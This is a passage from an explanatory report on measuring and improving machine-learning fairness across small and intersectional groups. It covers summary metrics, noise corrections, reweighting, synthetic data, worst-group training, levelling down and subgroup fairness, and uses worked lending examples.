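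The summaries so far also don't show which group comes last. Swapping the results of Black women and white men would leave them all unchanged, provided the two groups were the same size. Wang and colleagues find this surprising in a field that claims to care about the history of oppressed groups. They recommend that auditors who compare pairs of groups choose the pairs for a reason, as social scientists do when they compare working-class women with working-class men. They also caution against always using white men as the reference group, since this can suggest that white men are the norm.

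### Do the same groups stay at the bottom?

Wang and colleagues examined what the maximum difference misses in practice, using their Californian income data and the algorithms described earlier. They ranked four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) by TPR, with 1 as the highest. The table shows the average ranks of the groups with the lowest and highest base rates (here, shares of high earners).

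| Algorithm | Maximum difference (points) | Rank of group with lowest base rate | Rank of group with highest base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 13.9 ± 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| RWT (reweighting) | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| RDC | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| LOS | 4.7 ± 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| GRP | 18.2 ± 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GRY | 6.7 ± 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Reweighting cut the maximum difference from 13.9 points to 2.8, but the group with the lowest base rate still ranked below the group with the highest, as it did with every other algorithm.

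Equal opportunity doesn't require a group with few high earners to have a low TPR, because the model could still recognise those high earners. But a model that learns that high incomes are rare in a group will tend to lower its predicted probabilities for everyone in it, including its high earners, and that reduces the group's TPR.

A rank doesn't show how large the gaps between groups are, so third place matters little if the best and worst groups are only 2.8 points apart. Wang and colleagues worry that small disadvantages can add up. If every lender's model slightly disadvantages the same group, its members will be slightly more likely to be refused wherever they apply. That would harm them, but how much would depend on how many such models they encounter and whether the models reject the same individuals.

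With more groups, the researchers used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of groups and checks whether the one with the higher base rate also has the higher TPR:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

For example, suppose four groups have base rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and TPRs of 70%, 75%, 74% and 80%. Five of the six pairs of groups are in the same order on both measures and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means the TPRs rank the groups exactly as the base rates do, and a tau near 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

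In one comparison, the rank correlation was statistically significant for five of the six algorithms. GRY had the smallest maximum difference, but RWT had the lowest rank correlation, so the best algorithm depended on the measure. Across several combinations of attributes, RWT and RDC were less likely than GRP and GRY to reproduce the ranking in the data.

Tau can't replace the maximum difference, because it doesn't measure the size of gaps. A model with TPRs between 79% and 80% could have a tau of 1, while a model with very large gaps could have a tau of 0 if those gaps were unrelated to base rates. Wang and colleagues suggest adding one or two such figures to the usual summary while a team is developing a model, and reporting every subgroup's results before deployment.

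### Why a fair model can look unfair

Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate for every group, and an auditor tests it on 25 people from each. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/25), or 6 percentage points. Some groups will score above 90% by chance and others below, and the maximum difference is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The table gives approximate expected results, using the normal distribution.

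| Summary | True value | Expected with 4 groups | Expected with 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum difference | 0 points | 12 points | 22 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 90% | 84% | 79% |
| Average gap | 0 points | 7 points | 7 points |

All three summaries make the fair model look unfair. For the first two, the error grows with the number of groups, because more groups give more chances of an extreme result. The error in the average gap depends only on how many people are in each group.

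Lum and colleagues show that this exaggeration affects every summary they examined, including the maximum difference, the max-min ratio and the variance. In their main simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and the exaggeration increased with the number of groups. This can mislead a team that is checking whether its model treats people less equally by age or by language. If the data have 15 age groups and 40 languages, language will tend to look worse even if the true disparities are identical. The team may then sacrifice accuracy to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

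For the variance, the size of the error is known:

expected variance of the measured rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error.

An auditor can therefore estimate the second term and subtract it, treating any negative result as zero. Lum and colleagues trace this correction to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. In the lending example, the variance of the four TPRs is 283 squared points and the average squared standard error is 39, which leaves 244. Taking square roots gives the typical spread in percentage points, which falls from 16.8 to 15.6. Sampling noise explains little of the disparity in this example, but it would explain all of it in the example with 25 people per group.

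A confidence interval for the corrected variance needs a further correction, because the bootstrap resamples data that already contain sampling noise and adds a second round of it. In simulations with 100 groups and a model that treated them all equally, 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much from each bootstrap result as from the original estimate. Their "double-corrected" intervals contained the true value 93% to 99.7% of the time.

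On the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between the five racial groups and between the eight age groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both attributes, so the test data could not rule out equal TPRs. The corrected variance is a good way to compare the overall spread along different attributes, but it doesn't show which group differs from the others or whether that group does better or worse.

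### Counting only the part of a gap that noise can't explain

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* averages the significant excess described earlier across gaps. A gap's significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Unlike a list of groups that pass or fail a test, this average accounts for the size of each disparity, so a team can use it to rank or train models. The table shows the score for the lending model's TPRs, using ordinary large-sample intervals.

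| Group | Gap from everyone else (points) | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | −31.3 | −53.4 to −9.1 | 9.1 |
| Black men | 8.9 | 0.7 to 17.2 | 0.7 |
| White women | 5.0 | −2.0 to 12.0 | 0 |
| White men | −5.0 | −12.3 to 2.3 | 0 |

The score is the average of the last column, 2.4 points. That figure alone gives little sign that the model refuses half of the creditworthy Black women.

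The score also depends on how much data the auditor has. With four times as many applicants and the same rates, the intervals would be half as wide and the score would rise to 7.0, making the unchanged model look almost three times as unfair. The score is therefore unsuitable for comparing models tested on datasets of different sizes, and a company that wants a good score has a reason to keep its test set small. In contrast, noise inflates the maximum difference, so a company reporting that measure would usually benefit from testing more people.

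### Does every group get good enough results?

Himmelreich and colleagues make these incentives one of their criteria for a good measure. They argue that a measure shouldn't discourage people from collecting data or set a lower standard for some groups than for others. They also propose asking whether every group gets good enough results, instead of the usual question of whether groups get equal results.

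A team first chooses a minimum acceptable performance, c. For each group, with measured performance m and n people, it then calculates

lower bound = m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

upper bound = m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

Under the *optimist's test*, the model counts as fair unless some group's upper bound is below c. For example, if c is 70% and the model is 67% accurate for a group of 1,000, the upper bound is about 69.4%, so the model fails. Under the *pessimist's test*, the model counts as unfair unless every group's lower bound is above c.

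Each test can also produce a score, which is the highest standard the model could meet. The optimist's score is the lowest of the groups' upper bounds, and the pessimist's score is the lowest of their lower bounds. In the lending example, Black women determine both:

| Group | Creditworthy applicants | TPR | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 20 | 50% | 32% | 68% |
| Black men | 80 | 88% | 81% | 94% |
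| White women | 200 | 83% | 79% | 87% |
| White men | 200 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

If the lender requires a TPR of at least 70% for every group, the model fails both tests. If it requires 60%, the model passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's.

Now suppose the lender tests 80 creditworthy Black women instead of 20, and the model again approves half of them. The bounds narrow, so the optimist's score falls from 68% to 59% and the pessimist's rises from 32% to 41%. The model no longer passes the optimist's test at 60%. A company that has to pass that test therefore has a reason to avoid testing many people from groups its model may serve badly. The pessimist's test would give it a reason to find more of them.

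Himmelreich and colleagues checked the incentives on widely used fairness datasets by training models on larger and larger samples. The optimist's score tended to rise with more data, which they take as a sign that the test doesn't discourage data collection in practice. But the scores rose partly because the models improved with more training data. Collecting more data only to test a finished model doesn't improve the model, so the lending example is a better guide for an auditor who does that.

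Both tests use the large-sample formula, which is unreliable for tiny groups. If the model approves both members of a group of two, the lower bound is 100%, so even under the pessimist's test, two approvals would count as proof of excellent performance. The Bayesian interval described earlier would fix this.

With many groups, the optimist's test also needs a correction for multiple testing, since a bad result by chance in one group is enough to fail a good model. The pessimist's test needs no correction to avoid passing bad models, because every group has to pass separately, but this requirement makes the test very hard to pass. If each of 20 groups has a 90% chance of passing and their results are independent, the chance that all of them pass is only about 12%.

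A deeper objection to a "good enough" standard is that it permits large inequalities. A model with a TPR of 75% for Black women and 99% for everyone else would meet a minimum of 70%. But a company can't improve its score on such a standard by making results worse for the better-off groups. A minimum standard makes sense for a medical test, where each patient mainly needs an accurate result. It makes less sense for jobs, because applicants compete with one another and an advantage for one group is a disadvantage for the rest.

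### How much does the choice of summary matter?

*Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) breaks the choice of summary into three steps: deciding what to compare each group with, how to combine the resulting gaps, and whether to give some gaps more weight. A team might give small groups less weight to reduce noise, or more weight to protect people whom the data under-represent. It could also give more weight to gaps between groups that differ on several attributes, such as young white men and older Black women.

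The researchers compared several patterns of results for four groups. In every pattern, the lowest rate was 10% and the highest was 90%, so the maximum difference was always 80 points. But which pattern looked fairest depended on which of the other summaries was used. The table illustrates this with invented rates for three of the patterns.

| Pattern | Groups' rates | Average gap | Largest gap from the average | Pairs more than 20 points apart | Pairs more than 60 points apart |
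|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated group | 10%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 40 points | 60 points | 50% | 50% |
| Two blocks | 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 53 points | 40 points | 67% | 67% |
| Gradual spread | 10%, 37%, 63%, 90% | 44 points | 40 points | 100% | 17% |

The first pattern ranks worst by largest gap from the average because of its isolated group, but it ranks best by average gap. The gradual spread ranks worst if the auditor counts every gap above 20 points and best if the auditor counts only gaps above 60 points.

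The same thing happened with real data. Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard models on Adult and measured their TPRs for ten groups defined by race and sex. Each model was the fairest according to at least one summary. A support vector classifier had the smallest maximum difference but came last on every summary that counted the gaps above a threshold. A decision tree did poorly on summaries that added up the gaps but had the smallest share of gaps above 20 points.

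Some of that disagreement may be noise. Lum and colleagues note that some groups defined by race and sex in Adult have fewer than 50 people, and the TPR uses only the high earners among them. Monnier and colleagues don't report uncertainty for these rankings, so a different test set might have produced different winners. But the summaries also disagree on the invented patterns above, where the rates are exact and there is no noise.

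The disagreement also tends to grow with the number of groups. Monnier and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of results and ranked them by several summaries. The rank correlation between pairs of summaries ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Real results aren't random, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The researchers recommend choosing a summary according to the harm that matters most. For a tool that predicts reoffending, they suggest comparing false positive rates and counting only large gaps, because the main concern is that one group faces a much higher risk of wrongful imprisonment. For broad inequalities in income, they suggest comparing selection rates and adding up all the gaps, because many moderate disparities may matter more than one extreme case. A team should choose its summary before it compares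 models. Otherwise, it may be able to find one that favours the model it already prefers, which was possible for any of the seven models trained on Adult.

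## How can a model be trained when some groups have few examples?

Ordinary training minimizes the average error across everyone in the training data. If the data contain 2,000 white men and 20 Black women, the women make up about 1% of that average. A change that prevents four errors among the women but causes five among the men raises the average error, even though it helps a fifth of the women and harms only 0.25% of the men.

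When some groups have few examples, collecting more data in the same proportions won't solve the problem. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove that under certain conditions an imbalance between groups creates a gap in true positive rates (TPRs) even with unlimited data. The gap arises because the model applies one decision rule to everyone and fits it mainly to the larger group. A team that can't collect more data on the smaller group has to change how it uses the data it has.

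### Giving small groups more weight

*Reweighting* multiplies each person's error by a weight before averaging. If a dataset has 20 women and 2,000 men, giving each woman a weight of 100 and each man a weight of 1 makes the two groups count equally. *Resampling* has much the same effect by repeating each woman's record 100 times or discarding most of the men's records.

A common version of weighting also takes outcomes into account. Each person's weight is the number of people who would share their group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do. Suppose 40% of all applicants repaid a loan, but only 10 of the 100 in a small group did. If group and outcome were unrelated, 40 would have repaid, so each of the 10 gets a weight of 4. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested this method and eleven others on medical data in *FairSelect*.

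Reweighting a group's examples adds no information about the group. Suppose half of the people in each group would repay a loan, and the team estimates repayment rates from its data.

| Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Women's rate, from 20 women | 11 percentage points |
| Women's rate, from the same 20 women with a weight of 100 each | 11 points |
| Women's rate, from 2,000 different women | 1.1 points |
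| Overall rate, everyone weighted equally | 1.1 points |
| Overall rate, with a weight of 100 for each woman | 5.6 points |

The weighted women count as 2,000 people but are as noisy as 20, and they pass that noise on to the overall estimate. A standard formula for the effective sample size shows how much information remains:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 4,000² / (2,000 × 1² + 20 × 100²) ≈ 79.

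For estimating an overall average, the weighted data on 2,020 people are about as useful as unweighted data on 79. If one woman defaulted because of an unusual illness, her default counts 100 times in training. With 500 women and a weight of 4 each, the effective sample size would be 1,600 out of 2,500, so reweighting reduces the effective sample size much less when a group is only moderately small.

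### Making artificial examples

Another approach is to add artificial members of the small group. The best-known technique for tabular data is SMOTE, short for synthetic minority over-sampling technique. It picks a real example, picks one of that example's nearest neighbours in the same group, and places a new example at a random point between them:

new example = original + u × (neighbour − original), where u is a random number from 0 to 1.

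If one woman earns $30,000 and owes $5,000, her neighbour earns $40,000 and owes $9,000, and u is 0.25, the artificial applicant earns $32,500 and owes $6,000. The new records are more varied than exact copies, so the model is less likely to memorise individuals. But each new record lies between two real ones, so if none of the 20 women is self-employed, SMOTE will not produce a self-employed woman.

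Ma and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding artificial examples is equivalent to reweighting. Any advantage over reweighting must therefore come from filling in sparse regions of a limited dataset, or from outside knowledge built into the generator. In one simulation, they kept the training set at 6,000 people and shrank one of two groups from 3,000 to 60. Balancing the data with SMOTE reduced the TPR gap substantially, and generally more than reweighting did, but the results became unstable near the most extreme imbalance.

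Making every group the same size isn't always best either. Creditworthy people in two groups may have different incomes or debts, so one decision rule can treat them unequally even when the groups are equally large. Ma and colleagues therefore propose trying different amounts of artificial data for each combination of group and outcome. They test each option on real data held back from training and reject any that lowers accuracy too much. In their simulation, this narrowed the gap between groups more than exact balancing did, though it reduced accuracy modestly. The smallest combination in that simulation had 1,000 people. Splitting 20 women into three parts for checking would leave about seven in each, too few to show which option was best.

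### Does generated data help small groups?

Modern generative models can produce more realistic records and images than SMOTE, but it matters where their information comes from. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generators that learn only from the team's own dataset from those that draw on outside data. The first kind can smooth the model's decision rule but can't add facts about people the dataset lacks. The paper cites studies in which such generators did no better, or only modestly better, than copying records or using SMOTE.

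*Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Adding generated records to seven small datasets raised AUC by an average of 16%, and plain resampling usually helped much less. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person with a positive outcome above a random person with a negative one, so random guessing gives 50%.) But the reported figures are for whichever generator and amount of data worked best on each dataset, which tends to overstate the benefit. The datasets were also small overall, which is a different problem from having one small group in a large dataset.

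The strongest results for subgroups come from medical imaging, where image generators can learn from large outside collections. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) found that training first on synthetic X-rays improved a classifier for all eight groups defined by sex and race in one dataset and for seven of eight in another, with no significant difference for Asian women. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), adding synthetic ultrasound images of under-represented age groups improved age prediction for those groups.

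Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in chest scans and measured performance in ten groups defined by sex and age, using a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. They spread the generated images evenly across every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis.

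| Training data | Average group score | Worst group score |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| The same real images plus 40,000 generated ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 generated images first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The order of training mattered a great deal. Mixing the 40,000 generated images with only 500 real ones made the classifier worse, because the flaws in the generated images outweighed the real data. Training on the generated images first and the real ones afterwards let the real images correct those flaws.

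Ibrahim and colleagues describe the last row as a hundredfold saving in real data. That overstates the saving, because their generator was trained on 62,829 other real images, which a team with 585 images would not have. The paper's description of its data suggests that they also tested these classifiers on those 62,829 images. If so, the generator was trained on the test set, and the reported gains may be too high.

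A generator can also handle small groups badly. *MedEqualizer* (2025) found that several generators of patient records produced far too many people from some combinations of age, race and gender. Rebalancing the data for one generator reduced the number of heavily over-represented groups only from 32 to 26.

Kulynych and colleagues point out that a team needs real test data from a group to find out whether artificial data helped that group, yet teams usually want artificial data because they are short of real data. They consider the approach workable when a team has hundreds of real examples for testing but would need thousands for training. With a group of only 20, a team could not reliably tell whether the artificial data had helped.

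### Moral objections to artificial people

Some artificial examples may be morally wrong to use even if they work. Wang and colleagues see no obvious moral problem with SMOTE, which manipulates abstract numerical data, but they are more troubled by generated faces. They write that some of the images researchers have made by altering a person's apparent race can feel akin to "the harmful performance of blackface".

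Critics dispute the use of *counterfactual* examples, such as a copy of a white man's loan application with the race changed to Black. They argue that race can't be changed in isolation, because the man's income, address and schooling might also have been different if he had been Black. The edited record may therefore not describe any real person.

Seeking out more photographs of an under-represented group also raises moral problems, because it can invade people's privacy or exploit them. Wang and colleagues ask whether generated faces might be acceptable if no person ever sees them, and leave the question open. Keeping the images private would remove much of the harm if it comes mainly from people seeing them, but a model trained on stereotyped images would still learn the stereotypes. Kulynych and colleagues cite a similar warning that artificial data may yield "caricatures" of minority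 groups.

Reweighting raises a milder concern. In some versions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights during training and so determines whose examples count for more. A team can at least inspect those weights afterwards.

### Can a model learn about one group from another?

Wang and colleagues suggest using data from real people in related groups instead. If income depends on education and working hours in the same way for everyone, a model trained on white men's records can predict Black women's incomes, so a shortage of Black women in the data does little harm.

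They tested this with their Californian census data. For each task, they trained the same neural network on one group at a time, always with the same number of people, and measured its AUC for Black women.

| Task | Trained on Black women | Trained on white women | Trained on Black men | Trained on white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 75 ± 1 | 76 ± 1 |
| Public health coverage | 74 ± 1 | 71 ± 1 | 73 ± 2 | 72 ± 2 |
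| Travel time to work | 67 ± 2 | 63 ± 2 | 64 ± 2 | 59 ± 1 |

For income, the choice of training group made almost no difference. For travel time, a model trained on Black women scored 67, while one trained on white men scored 59, nearly halving the advantage over guessing. For public health coverage, the differences were small and some of the intervals overlapped.

A second experiment tested whether training data from Black men and white women together could provide information about Black women that each group's data lacked alone. The researchers mixed the two groups in whatever ratio gave the best AUC for Black women on a validation set. They then replaced some of these people with Black women, keeping the total number the same, to see whether the AUC rose.

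For public health coverage, it barely rose, so the records of the other two groups already contained nearly all the information the model needed. It did rise for travel time, so the records of Black men and white women lacked some information about how Black women's records relate to their journeys to work. Wang and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy and say only that there *may* be an effect unique to Black women.

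A team deciding whether to pool groups can test whether a model trained without Black women predicts their outcomes as well as one trained on them. If it does, the team can use the larger dataset with some confidence. If it does worse, the team needs data on more Black women, and reweighting the few examples it has won't supply the missing information. The test needs data from a fair number of Black women, so it suits under-represented groups better than tiny ones.

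AUC also measures only whether the model ranks people correctly within a group. A model could rank Black women perfectly and still give nearly all of them scores below the approval threshold. The researchers chose AUC because it is unaffected by such shifts in scores, which a team can correct by adjusting the threshold. They also warn against assuming that groups with a shared label follow the same pattern. Gay men and gay women may have little in common for a given prediction.

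### Training for the worst-off group

*Worst-group training* changes the goal. Instead of the lowest average error over everyone, it looks for the model that minimises

the largest, over all groups, of (the group's average loss),

where loss is a numerical penalty for bad predictions. In practice, the algorithm typically measures each group's loss after every round of training and raises the weight of the groups that are doing worst. It is a form of reweighting in which the weights follow the model's mistakes instead of the groups' sizes. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) calls the goal "max-min fairness".

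Worst-group training has a clear moral appeal because its objective improves only when the worst-off group does better. But that group may be hard to predict. In the hospital example, group B's records were too uninformative for any model to do well, so worst-group training would keep focusing on group B and give too little weight to patients the model could help.

Tiny groups cause a different problem because luck strongly affects their measured error rates. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% in each of 40 groups, and the training data contain five people from each. There is a 91% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 60% or more by luck alone. Worst-group training will then concentrate on that group. A flexible model can fix the errors by memorising the five people, which brings their training loss close to zero without improving predictions for anyone else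 in the group. The algorithm then shifts to another group whose measured error rate is high by luck.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured this kind of overfitting with an ordinary fairness penalty, which adds the squared gaps between groups to the training loss. In simulated groups with about six positive examples each, the penalty reduced the average TPR gap by 9.0 percentage points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new people, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise.

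Stopping training early or using a simpler model limits how much the model memorises the few examples from small groups. A team can also exclude groups below a minimum size, but the method then doesn't protect those groups.

### When fairness makes everyone worse off

A method can narrow gaps by *levelling down*, which means making results worse for better-off groups without helping the worst-off one. In the invented lending example, the model approves 50% of creditworthy Black women and between 77% and 88% of every other group. The lender could equalise the rates by refusing another 150 creditworthy applicants from the other three groups, but no additional Black woman would get a loan. Approving six more creditworthy Black women instead would raise their rate to 80% and cut the largest gap from 37.5 points to 10.5.

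Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared several fairness methods on four prediction tasks from US census surveys. One of them, threshold optimisation, gives each group its own cut-off to equalise both true and false positive rates. On average, it lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst group defined by race and sex.

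Part of the cause is that moving a threshold can't make a model better at telling a group's positive and negative cases apart. If the model does this poorly for one group, the method can equalise both error rates only by making decisions for the other groups just as poor. Plain accuracy may overstate the damage, because a model can score well by favouring the more common outcome. When Tomar weighted both outcomes equally, accuracy still fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points in the worst group.

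A team would catch most of these cases if it checked accuracy as well as fairness. Among the settings in which threshold optimisation narrowed a race or sex gap, only 1.7% kept overall accuracy within 1 point of the original model's. In 94% of them, the gap between groups defined by both race and sex widened or accuracy fell for the worst such group. By comparison, when Tomar reran the unmodified model with a different random seed, the same thing happened in 55% of apparent improvements. The figures were 30% to 36% for reweighting and another method that changes the training data.

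Levelling down can also happen when nobody is trying to equalise groups. In another simulation, Ma and colleagues made positive examples in one group steadily rarer. The TPR gap grew at first but then shrank, because the model came to predict positive outcomes so rarely that it missed more and more positive cases in both groups.

Meta agreed in a legal settlement to even out who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the company's system reduced the differences the settlement measures. However, the system also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement doesn't prohibit this, and the researchers recommend that future settlements address it.

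The simplest safeguard is to compare each group's results with those of an ordinary model trained without any fairness method. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* uses this comparison in its definition of success, which requires narrower gaps between groups and no harm to any group. That standard is hard to meet when people compete for limited places, because helping one group can mean harming another. Such a trade-off still benefits one group, unlike levelling down, which narrows gaps without helping anyone.

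### Penalising only the gaps that the data support

An ordinary fairness penalty treats a 15-point gap in a group of six like a 15-point gap in a group of 600. SAFER, the training method proposed in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, penalises a gap mainly when there is good evidence that it isn't noise. It minimises

prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty,

where λ sets how much fairness counts. In each round of training, it calculates the penalty as follows:

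1. Convert each predicted probability into a near-decision. With a cut-off of 50%, a probability of 60% becomes 0.88 and one of 40% becomes 0.12. Training needs quantities that change smoothly, which yes-or-no decisions don't.
2. For each group, average these values over the members with a positive outcome, and find the gap from everyone else.
3. Measure the evidence for the gap. SAFER fits the data once with a separate rate for the group and once with a single shared rate, and takes twice the difference in log-likelihood. The square root of this, E, works like a number of standard errors.
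4. Set the group's threshold at 1.96 × gap / E, and penalise the part of the gap above it.
5. Average the penalties over all groups, add a very small penalty that applies whatever the evidence, and update the model.

Suppose two groups each have a gap of 15 points. In the group with few positive examples, E might be 1.1, which sets the threshold at 27 points, so the main penalty is close to zero. In the larger group, E might be 4.7, which sets the threshold at 6 points, so SAFER penalises the remaining 9 points of the gap. SAFER holds the threshold fixed during each update because training might otherwise lower the penalty by making the evidence look weaker instead of narrowing the gap.

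The first step matters because ordinary penalties often compare average probabilities. If a model gives everyone in one group a 40% chance and everyone in another a 60% chance, the averages differ by 20 points, but with a 50% cutoff the model rejects everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second.

The paper compares methods by *log loss*, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the outcomes that occurred. The table shows each method's lowest log loss among the settings that at least halved the model's average significant excess, the part of its gaps that noise can't explain.

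| Dataset | Groups | Training examples per group | SAFER | Ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 20 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 53 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health coverage | 71 | 352 | 0.520 | 0.522 |
| German Credit | 32 | 16 | 0.535 | 0.536 |

(The third column divides the size of the training set by the number of groups. The groups overlap, so many contain far more people than this.)

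SAFER did best on all four datasets, but by a substantial margin only on Adult. Its log loss there was 0.383, which means it typically gave the true outcome a probability of 68%, compared with 66% for the ordinary penalty. The comparison also somewhat favours SAFER, because every method was scored on the kind of disparity that SAFER's penalty targets.

On German Credit, the evidence threshold kept SAFER from responding to noise. Almost none of the gaps in this dataset are statistically detectable, so a fairness method has little to correct. With a fairly strong penalty (λ = 20), SAFER's log loss stayed at about 0.53, the same as a model with no penalty. Removing the threshold raised the log loss to about 0.69, which is what a model would score by giving every applicant a 50% chance of being a good risk. That is worse than the 0.61 it would score by giving every applicant the overall 70% chance.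 But the ordinary penalty in the table scored 0.536 on the same data, so careful tuning can also avoid this failure.

Waiting for evidence disadvantages small groups. In the simulated data, a true gap of 15 points was statistically detectable in about 95% of runs when a group had 120 positive examples, but in only 9% when it had five. SAFER would usually not apply its main penalty to the smaller group's gap, even though the harm was just as large. The paper recommends treating such a group as unresolved and looking for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which inputs it uses.

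In the same simulation, though, SAFER helped the smallest groups more than the ordinary penalty did. At a similar log loss, it narrowed their average gap on new people by 7.1 points, compared with 3.7. This may be partly because SAFER always applies a small penalty, and correcting well-supported gaps in larger groups may also have helped smaller ones. Withholding a noisy correction therefore doesn't always hurt the group concerned, but a team can't count on corrections for larger groups helping smaller ones in its own data.

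### Comparing fewer groups

Training can also become slow when there are many groups, because some methods compare every pair of groups. *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations* (Rus, Yates and de Rijke, 2026) tests whether a few comparisons are enough for ranking systems. Its methods alter the data before training so that people's records reveal less about their group. One version finds the largest gap between groups at each step and works only on that gap. Another, which needs less computation, compares the same two opposite groups throughout, such as European men and non-European women.

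Comparing only two opposite groups was often about as fair as comparing every pair, though no strategy was best everywhere. On medical data with groups defined by age, gender and race, this shortcut cut training time from an hour to under two minutes for one method, and from 42 minutes to 34 for another. The shortcut probably works because biases often add up. If both women and non-Europeans are at a disadvantage, bringing non-European women closer to European men should also help the groups in between.

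When the most disadvantaged group was too small, Rus and colleagues substituted a larger pair of opposite groups. With the slower method on the medical data, this raised the most disadvantaged group's share of the top 100 places from 1% to 9%, compared with 4% when the method used every pair, though these are differences of a few people. On the COMPAS criminal justice data, the same substitution reduced the group's share from 10% to 9%. The researchers attribute this to biases in that dataset that don't simply add together, which is when intersectional checks matter most.

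### Combining several fixes

Since each method has a different weakness, combining them might work better. Souligne and colleagues tested this with methods that change the data, the training or the final decisions. On artificial datasets, each built with a known bias, the methods generally worked as intended. Single methods reduced the gap in true and false positive rates by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and combinations by 3.3.

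The results were different for real patients. The researchers predicted strokes among 11,160 people with an irregular heartbeat and compared groups defined by race and gender. Only 22% of the single methods and 26% of the combinations narrowed the gap. On average, single methods widened it by 7 points and combinations by 16. Yet one of the best combinations, which added reweighting and balanced sampling to a random forest, cut the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 with little loss of accuracy.

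One likely reason is that each method is designed to correct a model that hasn't already been corrected. If reweighting has already raised a group's scores, a later step that lowers the group's threshold may overshoot. Some of the variation is probably also noise. The test data included 679 Black patients, and about 15% of all test patients had a stroke. If the rate was similar across groups, there were only about 50 strokes among Black women and 50 among Black men, so a few patients could move the gap by several points. A team that picks the best of many combinations on a test set this small should check its choice on new patients before relying on it.

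## Can fairness be checked across more groups than anyone can list?

An auditor can list the 32 subgroups in the diabetes data and test them one by one. This soon becomes impractical with more attributes. Census data with 12 sensitive attributes can define more than 56 million groups, and an attribute such as income has no fixed list of values. The auditor can instead define a family of groups by a rule and have a computer search it for the group the model treats worst. If the model treats that group acceptably, it treats every other group in the family acceptably.

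### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues call their version of this requirement *subgroup fairness*. A model satisfies it if, for every group in the family,

(group's share of the population) × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. A second version compares false positive rates. In that version, the first term is the share of the population who belong to the group and have a negative true outcome.

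The table applies the first version to the invented lending example, where the overall selection rate is 45%.

| Group | Share of applicants | Gap from overall rate | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 4% | 17.5 points | 0.007 |
| Black men | 16% | 4.4 points | 0.007 |
| White women | 40% | 1.75 points | 0.007 |
| White men | 40% | 1.75 points | 0.007 |

The product is the number of approvals a group has above or below what the overall rate would give it, divided by the total number of applicants. At the overall rate, the model would have approved 18 of the 40 Black women, but it approved 11, which is 7 too few among 1,000 applicants. Each of the other groups is also 7 approvals above or below its expected number. All four groups therefore score 0.007, and the model passes with γ set at 0.01, even though the gap in approval rate is ten times as large for Black women as for white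 men.

The family of groups can't contain every possible set of people, because any model that makes mistakes would then fail the test. For example, the 100 creditworthy applicants the lending model refuses would form a group with an approval rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore allow only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from sensitive attributes. The rule may be a *conjunction*, such as "Black and female and over 60", or a *linear threshold*, which multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and takes everyone whose total is above a cut-off.

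### Why the worst group is hard to find

Searching for the worst group amounts to predicting the model's decisions from sensitive attributes alone. Take the earlier example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. Knowing only someone's race, or only their sex, doesn't help to predict its decisions. But the rule "accepted if a Black man, otherwise refused" is right for 75% of people, and it identifies a group with a very large disparity. When a model accepts half the population, a group's accuracy as a prediction rule is exactly

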